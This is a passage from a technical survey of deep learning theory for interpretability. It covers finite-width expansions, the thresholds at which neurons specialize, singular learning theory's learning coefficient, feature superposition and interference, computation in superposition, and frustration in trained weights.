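Calculating more terms of the series does not always help, because the trained network may be too far from the Gaussian starting point. In the theory of modular addition, neurons jump from weights near zero to large cosine waves when a second minimum becomes deep enough. A series around the first minimum describes only small movements near it, so it does not capture the jump to the second.

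The same problem can arise with probabilities. Suppose a task has two solutions, and the second is e^(−cN) times as probable as the first. With c = 0.01 and N = 100 neurons, about 27 percent of networks use the second solution. But e^(−cN) shrinks faster than any power of 1/N, so the second solution contributes nothing to any term of the series. If additional data makes c negative, most wide networks will switch to the second solution while the series still describes the first.

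Even when the series includes feature learning, its first term may miss the benefit. *Lecture notes* (2026) cites a result for deep linear networks in a teacher-student setting, where feature learning affects the test error only at second order or higher. An account that stops at order 1/N could therefore show the representations changing without explaining why that would improve predictions.

A better remedy is to determine the kernel from the training data at the outset, so that feature learning no longer has to be a small correction. *Lecture notes* contrasts Bayesian methods that do this with two kinds of expansion, one that requires a small nonlinearity and one that requires small non-Gaussian cumulants. The Bayesian methods need neither condition, but they require solving a self-consistency problem for each task, which is much harder than applying the same correction to every network.

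### Adding a dictionary error to the width error

A readable account of a network usually replaces a population of neurons with a short list of features, which introduces error. Xodarev (2025), in *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, proposes a four-part bound that combines this error with the error from finite width. The bound applies to two-layer networks trained by gradient descent with added noise.

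| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Finite training set | More examples |
| Finite training time | Longer training |
| Finite width | More neurons, at a rate of 1/N |
| Short dictionary | More dictionary entries, up to a point |

The last part is what the S chosen dictionary entries leave out of the target function, plus a penalty proportional to λS, where λ is the noise strength. For example, suppose the squared coefficients of the target are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the penalty is exactly λS. With λ = 0.01, the best dictionary has about ten entries, and this part is about 0.2. Widening the network does not change this part, so the total levels off above zero as N grows.

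The assumptions are restrictive. The activation function must not grow too steeply, and extreme inputs must be rare. The activation must also be real-analytic (smooth enough to equal its power series around every point), which excludes ReLU. A small number of neurons must be able to approximate the target well. The 1/N rate also needs a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that the noise brings the neurons to equilibrium quickly. Xodarev takes this inequality from earlier work when the objective is convex and the reference distribution is suitable, and assumes it in other cases.

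The step from neurons to a dictionary is also questionable. Added noise spreads the neurons into a continuous distribution, as in the self-consistency equation for the mean-field limit. Xodarev's theorem places the "active" neurons on a finite number of points, up to changes that leave the function the same. Both can hold only if the active part excludes the spread caused by the noise, which would make it an idealization of the trained distribution. The dictionary also comes from an expansion of the target, so the bound does not apply to a sparse autoencoder trained on activations.

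The preprint has a single author and contains proofs and worked cases but no experiments. Its most useful contribution is that it separates errors that researchers could reduce independently. There is little reason yet to rely on its particular rates, or to assume that a language model's errors would add up in the same way.

### Physics and biology

Simon and colleagues compare the theory they hope for to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would mainly predict aggregate properties of training, representations and performance, while interpretability researchers would study the particular mechanisms of a particular network. Those researchers could use the theory to identify which variables matter and to better justify assumptions about features. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this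 so that it can be simple elsewhere.

The comparison fits the results on finite width fairly well. The ratio L/N can be used to judge when a Gaussian description of a random network is reliable, but not to find the nine neurons that compute a parity. A circuit of a few neurons inside a large network may be the kind of special case where the theory fails, and such circuits are often what interpretability researchers most want to explain.

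The division of labour need not be that strict, however. Barbier and colleagues ask which of the target's features a network can learn from a given amount of data, which they describe as a question about interpretability. Their theory predicts when it becomes worthwhile to look for a neuron that has learned a feature, though not which neuron that will be. In the theory, that point depends on the ratio of training examples to weights, so taking the width to infinity with a fixed training set would hide the transition.

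## Large training sets and the order of limits

Some features appear only once the number of training examples, n, passes a threshold, as in the teacher-student networks of the previous section. In some networks this threshold rises with the width, so the description of the network can depend on whether n or the width grows first.

### How many examples a feature needs

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate such thresholds with pen and paper. They assume Bayesian learning and start from the probability that an untrained random network already resembles the target function. Call this probability e^(−E). On average, each example can raise the odds of a well-fitting network by only a limited factor, so the data can make such a network likely only if

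$$n\gtrsim\frac{2\kappa}{k}\,E.$$

Here κ is the noise strength and k is the typical squared error of an untrained network. If both are about 1, the threshold has roughly the size of E. (The reduced entropy in Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem is the same kind of negative log probability, divided by the width.)

Calculating E exactly is rarely feasible, so Rubin and colleagues compare a few ways a random network could resemble the target by chance and keep the most probable one.

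Take a network with d inputs, two hidden layers of N₁ and N₂ neurons, and an output divided by √N₂. The target is a cubic function of a single weighted sum s of the inputs. One way to get a good fit is for M neurons in the second hidden layer to follow s. The input to a random neuron is spread about evenly over d directions, so following s closely is an event about √d standard deviations from typical, which adds d/2 to E for each neuron. The M neurons then need unusually large output weights, because otherwise they would contribute only about √(M/N₂) to the output. This adds N₂/(2M). The total is

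$$E(M)\approx\tfrac12\Big(Md+\frac{N_2}{M}\Big),$$

which is smallest at M = √(N₂/d), where it equals √(N₂d). (Rubin and colleagues keep only the scaling and drop constants such as the ½.)

With 100 inputs and 1,600 neurons in the second layer, E is 850 for one specialized neuron, 400 for four and 850 again for sixteen. The network should therefore begin to learn the cubic with about four specialists and a few hundred examples. If no neuron specializes, the network behaves like a kernel method and needs on the order of d³ examples, which is a million here. Widening the layer to 6,400 neurons doubles both the number of specialists and the number of examples at which they appear. That number keeps rising with the width N₂ until N₂ is about d⁵, or 10 billion neurons. Beyond that width, the kernel solution needs fewer examples.

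The neurons in the first hidden layer can specialize instead, while all the neurons in the second layer align slightly with the cubic. The penalty is then about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3), which, unlike √(N₂d), grows with the width of the first layer. In the example, it is about 250 for N₁ = 100 and 640 for N₁ = 1,600. Widening the first layer should therefore shift specialization from the first layer to the second.

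Rubin and colleagues observed this move in trained networks. When they widened the first layer, its number of specialists at first grew in proportion to N₁^(1/3), as predicted. Then neurons in the second layer took over and the first layer approached its random state. This is awkward for interpretability because the mechanism for the same task was in different layers at different widths.

They tested the threshold by increasing d and both widths in proportion. When they plotted the networks' agreement with the target against n/d, the results lay on a single curve, and the transition became sharper as d grew. This supports the estimate but does not isolate the effect of width, since the threshold should be proportional to d for both kinds of specialization when the widths grow in proportion to d. A more specific test used a network with one hidden layer of width N. With n and d fixed, the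 number of specialists grew in proportion to √(N/d).

The method is heuristic. Finding one efficient way to fit the target doesn't rule out a more efficient one, and the underlying bound can become uninformative when the noise is very small or the output is divided by N instead of √N. The scaling also depends on the activation function. For ReLU networks learning parity, the method predicts that the number of specialists stays fixed as width grows, consistent with the nine neurons in the parity network described earlier.

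### What the learning coefficient measures

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, fixes the network and lets n go to infinity. Its central quantity is the free energy, the negative log of a weighted average over all possible weights w:

$$F_n=-\log\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw\;\approx\;nL+\lambda\log n.$$

Here φ is the distribution of the weights before training, L_n is the average loss on the n examples, and L is its value at the best weights. The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. The share of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors.

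For example, suppose a linear neuron with incoming weight a and output weight b should contribute nothing. Its contribution is proportional to ab, so the loss is proportional to a²b². This loss is zero if either weight is zero, whereas a loss of a² + b² is zero only if both are. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, a²b² is below 0.0001 for 5.6 percent of all pairs, and a² + b² for only 0.008 percent. λ is ½ for a²b² and 1 for a² + b². The minima of a²b² form two crossing lines, and the crossing point is a singularity, which gives the theory its name.

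With n examples, we cannot reliably distinguish losses that differ by much less than 1/n. A random draw of the weights therefore has a probability of about n^(−λ) of being good enough. The negative log of this probability, λ log n, is the second term of the formula. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes λ as measuring the effective number of parameters, which is lower where more of the parameters are redundant.

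The formula also applies separately to different regions of the weights, and the region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Because the loss term grows with n and the complexity term only with log n, a simple solution with a high loss can be the most probable when there are few examples, then become less probable than a more accurate, more complex one as n increases.

### From five features to six

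*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Each input has exactly one active feature. The network gives each feature a direction in the plane, and the directions often form a regular polygon.

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with the sixth feature missing | 7 | 0.0687 |
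| Pentagon, with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon, with all six features | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

In these solutions, λ is half the number of parameters that the solution fixes. The hexagon fixes twelve coordinates and six biases, except for one rotation of the whole figure, so λ is 17/2. The plain pentagon leaves the sixth direction and its bias free, so it fixes three fewer parameters.

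Leaving out the constant terms, we estimate that the hexagon should replace the plain pentagon at about 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues' likelihood uses half the squared error, so the hexagon lowers the negative log likelihood by about 0.0103 per example, which at that point balances its extra penalty of 1.5 log n. At 500 examples the pentagon is about 65 times as probable, and at 2,000 the hexagon is about 9,000 times as probable. A difference of 3 between the constant terms would move the crossing by about a third.

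Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed the main transition that the theory predicts. When they trained the network with SGD, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly as the directions rearranged, and the estimated λ jumped at each drop. So in this network, λ tracks a change that a person can recognize, such as the arrival of a sixth feature. But the SGD changes happen over training time, not as the number of examples grows. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a Bayesian transition lies behind each sudden change during training.

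Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and coauthor of the paper, argues that such transitions are hard to prove in realistic networks, but that one can estimate λ in two regions and compare the estimates. A higher λ in the more accurate region is evidence that a transition exists.

### Whether real networks have enough data

The toy network has only 18 parameters, so a transition at 1,000 examples happens at more than 50 examples per parameter. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes networks with many parameters at any realistic number of training examples.

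One reason is that the theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters as n grows. The terms it treats as constant in n can be enormous in a large network. Suppose a weight w has a loss of 0.0005w² and a standard Gaussian distribution before training. Its λ is ½, so at 1,000 examples the formula gives ½ log 1,000, or 3.45, for this weight. The exact value is 0.35, because the data have barely begun to constrain the weight. The neglected constant is nearly as large as the term in the formula, and with a million such weights the total error is about 3 million.

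In the same example, estimates of λ grow with the number of training examples, n. To compute the simplest estimate, one lets the weights drift at random around a trained solution and multiplies the average rise in loss by n. For this weight, the result is 0.045 at 100 examples, 0.25 at 1,000 and 0.495 at 100,000. An estimate at moderate n therefore measures how much those n examples constrain the weights, and it can be much lower than λ.

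Vaintrob's other reason is that a tiny change to the loss can remove a singularity. Adding 0.000001(a² + b²) to the loss a²b² leaves a single ordinary minimum, with λ = 1 instead of ½. With far fewer than a million examples, the extra term is undetectable, and the network still behaves roughly as if the singularity were there. The theorem, however, concerns the limit of infinite data, where the extra term determines λ. Real networks have many such small errors. For instance, they approximate smooth functions with a finite number of neurons, so they rarely reach the idealized solution exactly.

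Vaintrob concedes that these two points are weak on their own. Worst-case theory often gives exponentially large sample requirements when far fewer samples are enough in practice. The dispute therefore depends on examples where we can calculate the Bayesian answer by other means.

### Modular addition and a power law

His first example is modular addition. In the mean-field theory, the complexity part of the free energy is proportional to the number of neurons, and its coefficient is an integral over the distribution of neurons. No single solution's neighborhood dominates this integral. Its value is generally not a rational number, unlike λ in singular learning theory, which always is.

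Vaintrob adds that, under some idealization, the mean-field prediction holds as long as the number of training examples n is below an exponential in the number of neurons. If the exponent were only 0.1 per neuron, the prediction for a network with 500 neurons would hold up to about 5 × 10²¹ examples. The argument is persuasive to the extent that the mean-field theory is right, but the detailed experiments testing that theory used a different task.

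The other example factors a matrix W into a product of two trainable matrices, a simplified model of a common way to fine-tune large networks. The Bayesian answer depends only on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W acts along each of its main directions. If some singular values are exactly zero, the theory makes a nontrivial prediction. This prediction becomes accurate once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

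In the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th value s close to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. A power law has no gap between large and small values, so there is no cutoff at which all the earlier values can be resolved and all the later ones treated as zero. For example, with α = 0.5, 1/s² is about i, so resolving the first hundred values requires n to be much larger than 100, while ignoring the next one requires n to be much smaller than 101. As n grows, further directions keep becoming resolvable.

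Vaintrob reports that the singular prediction doesn't even have the right power law for the free energy in this case. But he leaves out much of the calculation and acknowledges two possible objections. The part of the singular values that departs from the power law might be what matters, or the factorization might be a poor model of learning in general. His argument that there is no gap is more robust, since it follows directly from the shape of the singular values.

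### What estimates of λ can still tell us

Defenders of the theory deny that it is a theory of infinite data. In the discussion of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one argues that most of the theory's mathematics deals with the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss over all data. Dropping lower-order terms is also standard throughout applied mathematics and physics. On this view, researchers need experiments to determine when the approximation is valid. Chen and colleagues' result supports the theory here, since the predicted transition did occur at finite n.

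A critic in the same discussion replies that one can also work out particular cases on paper, as Vaintrob tried to do. He expects networks, especially very wide ones, to generalize correctly long before the leading terms of the formula outweigh the neglected ones, and suspects that the usual estimates of λ are far from its true value.

The two sides disagree less about the estimates themselves. Vaintrob praises experiments by Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to neural networks. He also cites his own work with Nina Panickssery on networks trained to do modular addition. The estimated λ tracked the description length of the algorithm a network had learned, so it distinguished networks that generalize from networks that memorize. But because the measured quantity doesn't depend on any singularity, he would call it a heat capacity, which is physicists' name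 for the same kind of measurement.

This seems the better reading for large networks. An estimate made at a stated n indicates how much structure the data constrain, whether or not it equals the λ of the theorem. To claim that it equals λ, researchers would have to show that the estimate stops changing as n grows, and Vaintrob thinks that it keeps changing in the cases of interest.

Both sides also treat the network as a sample from the Bayesian posterior, whereas ordinary training uses SGD. The defender quoted above agrees that the theory does not explain why SGD generalizes, but he expects the posterior to predict much of what SGD does. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) partly support this in *Almost Bayesian*. They find that late in training, under reasonable settings, SGD's weights around a solution effectively follow a tempered posterior, which counts the data more or less heavily than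 the ordinary posterior does. Their result applies only if the weights settle into a steady distribution around that solution.

### Data first or width first

The network with the cubic target shows what the order of limits changes. With 100 inputs and a wide first layer, the estimates from the start of this section give:

| Order of limits | Examples needed | What carries the cubic |
|---|---|---|
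| Data first, with N₂ = 1,600 | about 400 | about 4 specialized neurons |
| Data first, with N₂ = 160,000 | about 4,000 | about 40 specialized neurons |
| Width first | about 1,000,000 | a fixed kernel, with no specialists |

If the number of examples n grows first, at a fixed width, it eventually passes the threshold and the network has specialists. But the threshold rises with width, so if the width grows first, the threshold eventually exceeds any fixed n and the network has no specialists. With 10,000 examples, this happens at about a million neurons. A description in terms of particular neurons can be correct up to that width, but wider networks have no specialists to describe.

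Letting n grow after the width gives nearly the same output as the opposite order, but through different internal steps. An infinitely wide network also learns the cubic from enough examples, and its output then matches a narrower network's up to a small approximation error. But it computes the cubic as a weighted sum of fixed random functions, while the narrower network uses neurons that follow s.

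Dividing the output by N instead of √N makes the order of limits less important for what a network can learn. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem then gives a polynomial bound on the number of examples even at infinite width, so the threshold cannot rise indefinitely. The order still affects the free energy. The complexity term is λ log n with a fixed λ if n grows first, but is proportional to the number of neurons if the width grows first.

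In practice, training often follows neither order. Language model developers, for instance, tend to increase the number of weights and the amount of text together. For a feature in such a model, the useful quantity would be the ratio of n to that feature's threshold. Rubin and colleagues have estimated thresholds for simple attention layers, but their method does not yet cover transformers in general or features that share directions in superposition.

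## Sparse activity and interference between features

Describing a layer in terms of features usually means listing the features active on the current input, with their strengths. When features are in superposition, they interfere more as more of them become active, so the list describes the layer well only when few are active at once.

### The size of the reading error

Suppose that a layer has h dimensions and m features, and that each feature has a random direction φ of length 1. If features 1 to k are active at strength 1 and the rest are inactive, the activation vector is φ₁ + … + φₖ. The simplest way to read feature 1 is to take the dot product of this vector with φ₁:

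$$\varphi_1\cdot(\varphi_1+\dots+\varphi_k)=1+\sum_{j=2}^{k}\varphi_1\cdot\varphi_j.$$

The 1 is the true strength, and the sum is interference. Each overlap φ₁·φⱼ has mean zero and variance 1/h, because the squares of a random unit vector's h coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average. The k−1 overlaps are independent, so their variances add up, and the interference has a standard deviation of √((k−1)/h). An inactive feature picks up interference from all k active ones, so its standard deviation is slightly larger, √(k/h). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of all the readings for a closely related model.

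With 1,000 dimensions, the noise in each feature's reading is about 0.1 when 11 features are active and about 0.32 when 101 are. If there are 100,000 possible features and we count a feature as active when its reading is above 0.5, the resulting list is nearly perfect with 11 active features but useless with 101.

| Active features | Noise | Inactive features on the list | Active features missing from it |
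|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.1 on average | almost none |
| 101 | 0.32 | about 5,800 | about 6 |

The largest of m random readings is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero, which is 4.8 for 100,000 features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest false reading is about 0.48. This formula gives a slightly high value at this size, and a finite-size version that Li and colleagues use gives 4.26 standard deviations, or 0.43. A feature at strength 1 stands out from this background, but one at strength 0.3 does not, because about 140 inactive features have readings above 0.3.

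In general, the largest false reading is about √(2k ln m / h), so the list becomes exact in the limit where k ln m is small compared with h. The number of possible features, m, matters much less than the number of active ones, k. Increasing m from 100,000 to a million raises the largest false reading by about 10 percent, while increasing k tenfold more than triples it.

A network can arrange its directions only slightly better than at random. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap of m unit vectors in h dimensions. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound implies a typical overlap of at least 0.03146, compared with 0.03162 for random directions. The arrangement can still affect which features overlap. Two features that never occur together can share a direction with little error, while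 overlapping features that often occur together cause more error than the random calculation predicts.

### Typical inputs and worst-case inputs

These error estimates hold for a typical set of active features, but not for every set. For any inactive feature, consider the 11 features whose directions overlap most with its own. If exactly those 11 are active, the inactive feature has a reading of about 1.4, which is higher than the readings of most active features. Agreement on average therefore does not guarantee agreement on every input. According to Shi and colleagues, a fixed linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k², whereas the typical error depends only on k/h.

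Searching for a short list of features that together reproduce the whole activation vector is more accurate than testing features one at a time. With random feature directions, this search works for every combination of k active features out of m at a width proportional to k ln(m/k). Part of the error therefore comes from the method of reading the layer rather than from the layer itself. But the next layer of the network also starts by taking dot products, so interference affects the network as well as the researcher.

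### Toy models of superposition

The idea that trained networks accept some interference in order to represent more features comes from toy models by Elhage and colleagues (2022). Their network compresses a vector x of feature strengths into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstructs it as

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where the columns of W are the feature directions and training minimizes the squared error. When the features were sparse, the trained networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The pentagons and hexagons in the previous section are solutions of a network of this type.

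Shi and colleagues explain why sparsity matters using two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The hidden value is the first feature minus the second, and ReLU recovers both features unless they are active together, when they cancel and both appear absent. The expected total squared error is 2p². Keeping only one feature and always guessing 0 for the other gives an expected error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below ½. The shared dimension explains 89 percent of each feature's variance at p = 0.1 and 99 percent at p = 0.01.

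A purely linear reader never explains more than 50 percent, however sparse the features are. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, but only a nonlinear reader can exploit this, by discarding the small or negative readings that interference produces.

The same applies to the layer with 1,000 dimensions. If 11 of 100,000 features are active at a time, each feature's variance is about 0.00011, while the variance of the interference is 0.011, a hundred times as large. The raw readings therefore have a higher mean squared error than always guessing zero. Setting every reading below 0.5 to 0 and every other reading to 1 makes them almost perfect. A layer can therefore contain a feature even when a linear readout of it scores poorly.

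### Computing with features that overlap

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. It does this in superposition when it computes more functions than it has neurons and each neuron contributes to many functions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied this with a task called universal AND, in which the network receives m yes-or-no features, only a few of them active, and has to compute the AND of every pair.

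A single neuron can compute the AND of two features a and b that are each 0 or 1, since ReLU(a+b−1) is 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues instead let each neuron add up a random subset of the features, subtract 1 and apply ReLU, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a and b, they average all the neurons that have both in their subset.

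For example, suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each includes a given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then include both A and B.

- If only A and B are active, all 25 neurons give 1, and so does their average.
- If A and another feature C are active, only neurons that also include C respond. That is about one in 20, so the average is around 0.05 instead of 0.
- If C and a fourth feature D are active, a neuron responds only if it includes all four, which about one in 400 does.

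Each neuron includes about 50 features and therefore contributes to 1,225 pairs of features. The averages have a readable meaning even though no individual neuron does.

Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed maximum number of active features, this design keeps every reading within ε of the correct answer on every allowed input. The error is at most of order log⁴m/√N for N neurons, so the required width grows as log⁸m/ε². Apart from the logarithms, the error shrinks at the same 1/√N rate as the error in an average of independent draws. If the input features are in superposition, the required width is about √m/ε², apart from logarithms. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem gives no realistic estimate of width.

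Li and colleagues obtain sharper results for a simpler setup, in which every pair has its own threshold unit and all the units take the same stored vector as input. If k is much smaller than m, the vector needs between 2k ln m and 16k ln m dimensions, depending on whether one optimizes the thresholds and on what counts as success. Requiring the expected number of errors to vanish takes twice as many dimensions as requiring that there are usually no errors, because errors come in clusters. One feature with an unusually high false reading can corrupt its AND with many other features, so a rare bad input produces many errors and raises the expected count.

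Hänni and colleagues also prove that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, every pairwise AND can be read to within a small error by adding the activations of the neurons for which A and B have weights of the same sign and subtracting the others. This complicates the interpretation of real networks, because a researcher can find an AND that training did not put there and that no later layer uses.

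### Why computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds, which limit how far a network can take this sharing. They consider a family of tasks that require the same m′ ANDs but differ in the order of the outputs. A network architecture must be able to compute any of these orders, given suitable weights.

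The argument counts the possible tasks. There are m′! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes 2.3 million weights, roughly one 1,520 × 1,520 matrix. The proof still holds if the network makes errors on a fixed fraction of the tested inputs. In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision needs a width of at least about √(m′ log m′). If only a few of the m′ outputs are active at a time, storing which ones are active takes a width proportional to log m′.

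Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that compute these tasks exactly with about √m′ log m′ neurons, so their lower bound is nearly tight. The basic construction allows at most two active inputs, and the number of neurons required rises steeply as more are allowed.

A width of about √m is enough to compute the roughly m²/2 outputs of universal AND. Shi and colleagues point out that this does not violate the lower bound, because the bound applies to an architecture that has to handle arbitrary choices of outputs, whereas universal AND is a single fixed task. No bits are needed to specify which outputs the network computes or in what order. For interpretability, this means a short list of active features does not guarantee a short account of how the network computes them. If the connections between features follow no simple rule, a complete account of the computation needs about as much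 information as the weights contain.

### Errors over many layers

In a deep network, each layer receives the reading errors of the layer before. If the readings of a and b are each 0.01 too high, ReLU(a+b−1) can be 0.02 too high. In the worst case the error doubles at every layer and reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to tell a 0 from a 1.

Small errors in yes-or-no features can be removed completely because the correct value is always 0 or 1. The function 2ReLU(x−¼) − 2ReLU(x−¾) does this by sending every reading below ¼ to 0 and every reading above ¾ to 1. Applying it to each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, more than the network has. Hänni and colleagues therefore designed a correction layer that reduces interference in many features at once while keeping them in superposition. It works for up to about N^1.5 features.

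By alternating between computing and correcting errors, a network of width N can imitate a very deep circuit with about N^1.5 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors and a sparsity factor. For N = 10,000, N^1.5 is a million. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the published argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Adler and Shavit instead prevent errors from accumulating by recovering the exact values and re-encoding them at each stage.

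*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) studies the related problem of fitting many small networks into a larger one, using constructions that also rely on sparse weights. If only one of the small networks is active at a time, it receives no interference from the others. Gibson (2025) designed a construction with no error for that case.

### What small trained networks learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on universal AND, which means computing the AND of every pair of inputs. The networks typically had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs of 100 input features, three of which were active at a time. Each input and output had its own coordinate, so only the neurons were scarce.

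The networks learned a different solution from the one Hänni and colleagues constructed. Each neuron read all of the features rather than a small subset, with weights that took one of two values in no apparent pattern, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features A and B, the neurons fall into four classes, according to their weights for A and B. The AND of A and B is approximately the average response of the two classes whose weights match minus that of the two classes whose weights differ. Every neuron therefore contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. With ten or more active features, training began to favour degenerate solutions, such as adding the two features and multiplying by 0.4.

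Researchers have disputed the evidence for computation in superposition in a second toy model. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, and the loss was lower than for a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the others. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the architecture had accidentally mixed a little of each input into the target outputs of the others. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it on clean targets.

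Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the clean targets but changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. One error of 1 and ten errors of 0.3 give similar squared losses (1 and 0.9), but with fourth powers the ten small errors add up to only 0.08, while the single error still gives 1. The fourth power therefore favours computing every function slightly wrong over ignoring half of them. Their trained network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half.

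Each input had a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations to the neurons of another input's codeword of the same length, the strongest output was always the second input's. This is better evidence than a successful readout, because the effect of changing the network's activations was correctly predicted from the codewords.

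They then replaced all the weights with three numbers: one for connections inside a codeword, one for connections outside it, and one for the scale of the output. The loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords they generated themselves did equally well if the overlaps were small and every neuron had the same load. The assignment of neurons to inputs is therefore largely arbitrary.

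Like the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the network uses sparse, overlapping groups of neurons, but it has one layer, computes continuous values and has no correction step. Its outputs are also systematically too small, which limits the interference that reaches inactive outputs. Together, the experiments show that training can produce computation in superposition and that its form depends on the task and the loss.

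For language models, the evidence is indirect. A correction mechanism should make a network insensitive to small disturbances in its activations. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found this insensitivity in GPT-2 small, an early language model, but they call the evidence weak. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who also disturbed activations and reported error correction for specific features in large language models. Both results fit the theory, but they don't show that the models compute ANDs or other functions the way the constructions do.

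### Frustration, and weights without a readable meaning

If the assignment of neurons to features is arbitrary, some details of the weights may have no explanation in terms of the task. Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira tested this in 2026 with a sparse denoising task. The input is a long list of zeros with two or three ones, plus a little random noise on every entry, and the network has to return the list without the noise. They used a network with one hidden layer and effectively unlimited training data.

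He compared two networks with the same total number of weights. One had more hidden neurons than features, and its weights settled on five distinct values, apart from tiny numerical errors. The other had 3,072 features and 1,024 hidden neurons. Its weights also formed a few clusters, but they scattered irregularly within each one. The training sample was practically infinite, so random variation in the sample could not explain the scatter.

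His explanation uses the physics concept of frustration. A system is frustrated when no arrangement of its parts minimizes the energy of every interaction at once. For example, three magnets that can each point up or down are frustrated if every pair has a lower energy when its members point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs can do so, and six of the eight possible arrangements reach this lowest total energy. A large triangular lattice of such magnets has an enormous number of lowest-energy arrangements, most of which have no regular pattern.

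In the denoising network, the loss is lower when features have perpendicular directions. But 3,072 directions can't all be perpendicular in 1,024 dimensions, where the typical overlap is at least 0.026. Vaintrob's simplified mean-field model suggests that a random assignment of neurons to features is then about as good as any other. Some pairs of features share more neurons than others by chance, and training adjusts each weight slightly to compensate for the overlaps around it. This shifts the weights away from the centre of their cluster by irregular amounts. With enough neurons for every feature to have its own, these chance differences disappear, so equivalent weights take equal values.

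The theory predicts that the scatter becomes Gaussian in a suitable limit. In the experiment, the central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the outer ones seemed to have further structure, possibly two types of points. Vaintrob suggests that the network may be too small for the theory to apply, or that the assignment is not completely random.

He also chose an unusual setup to make the theory tractable. The activation function was the cube of tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and the neurons had no bias terms. He replaced ordinary squared error as the loss because nearly all the correct outputs are zero, so it would reward a network for always returning zeros. With a more common activation function and loss, the weights formed less regular clouds that the simple theory does not describe. The write-up is informal and relies mostly on plots of individual networks, so it makes frustration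 a plausible source of irregular weights but does not show how common it is.

If the explanation is right, a good description of such a network has a readable part and a statistical part. The readable part is that the network rounds each input to 0 or 1 and spreads the work for each feature over a group of neurons. The statistical part is the probability that a neuron belongs to a given feature's group and the spread of the weights around their typical values. Only a long list of accidental overlaps would explain why one weight is 1.43 and another 1.52.

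The network that computes 100 ReLUs might be another example. Its weights vary within codewords, and this variation accounts for part of the remaining gap in the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which explains about 67 percent of the variance. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assigned every neuron to the same number of codewords and refitted the weights, the weights still varied almost as much. Irregular overlaps between codewords could be the cause, though neither experiment tests this.

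A statistical description of the scatter predicts the average size of the errors, but not where they occur. A trained network's weights are fixed, so two features with an unusually large overlap interfere in the same way every time they are active together. A researcher has to look at the weights to find those pairs.

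## Strongly and weakly active features

Interference rarely produces strong activations, so a feature's strong activations are more reliable than its weak ones. Researchers tend to label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it strongly, so the label can fit those inputs and still be wrong for many of the other inputs that activate the feature. How much this matters depends on whether the rest of the network responds to weak activations.

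### Labels from the strongest examples

To label a neuron or a dictionary entry, researchers usually run the network on a large collection of text and look for something shared by the 10 or 20 inputs that activate the neuron or entry most strongly. In a collection of 164,246 sentences, the top 10 are 0.006 percent of the data.

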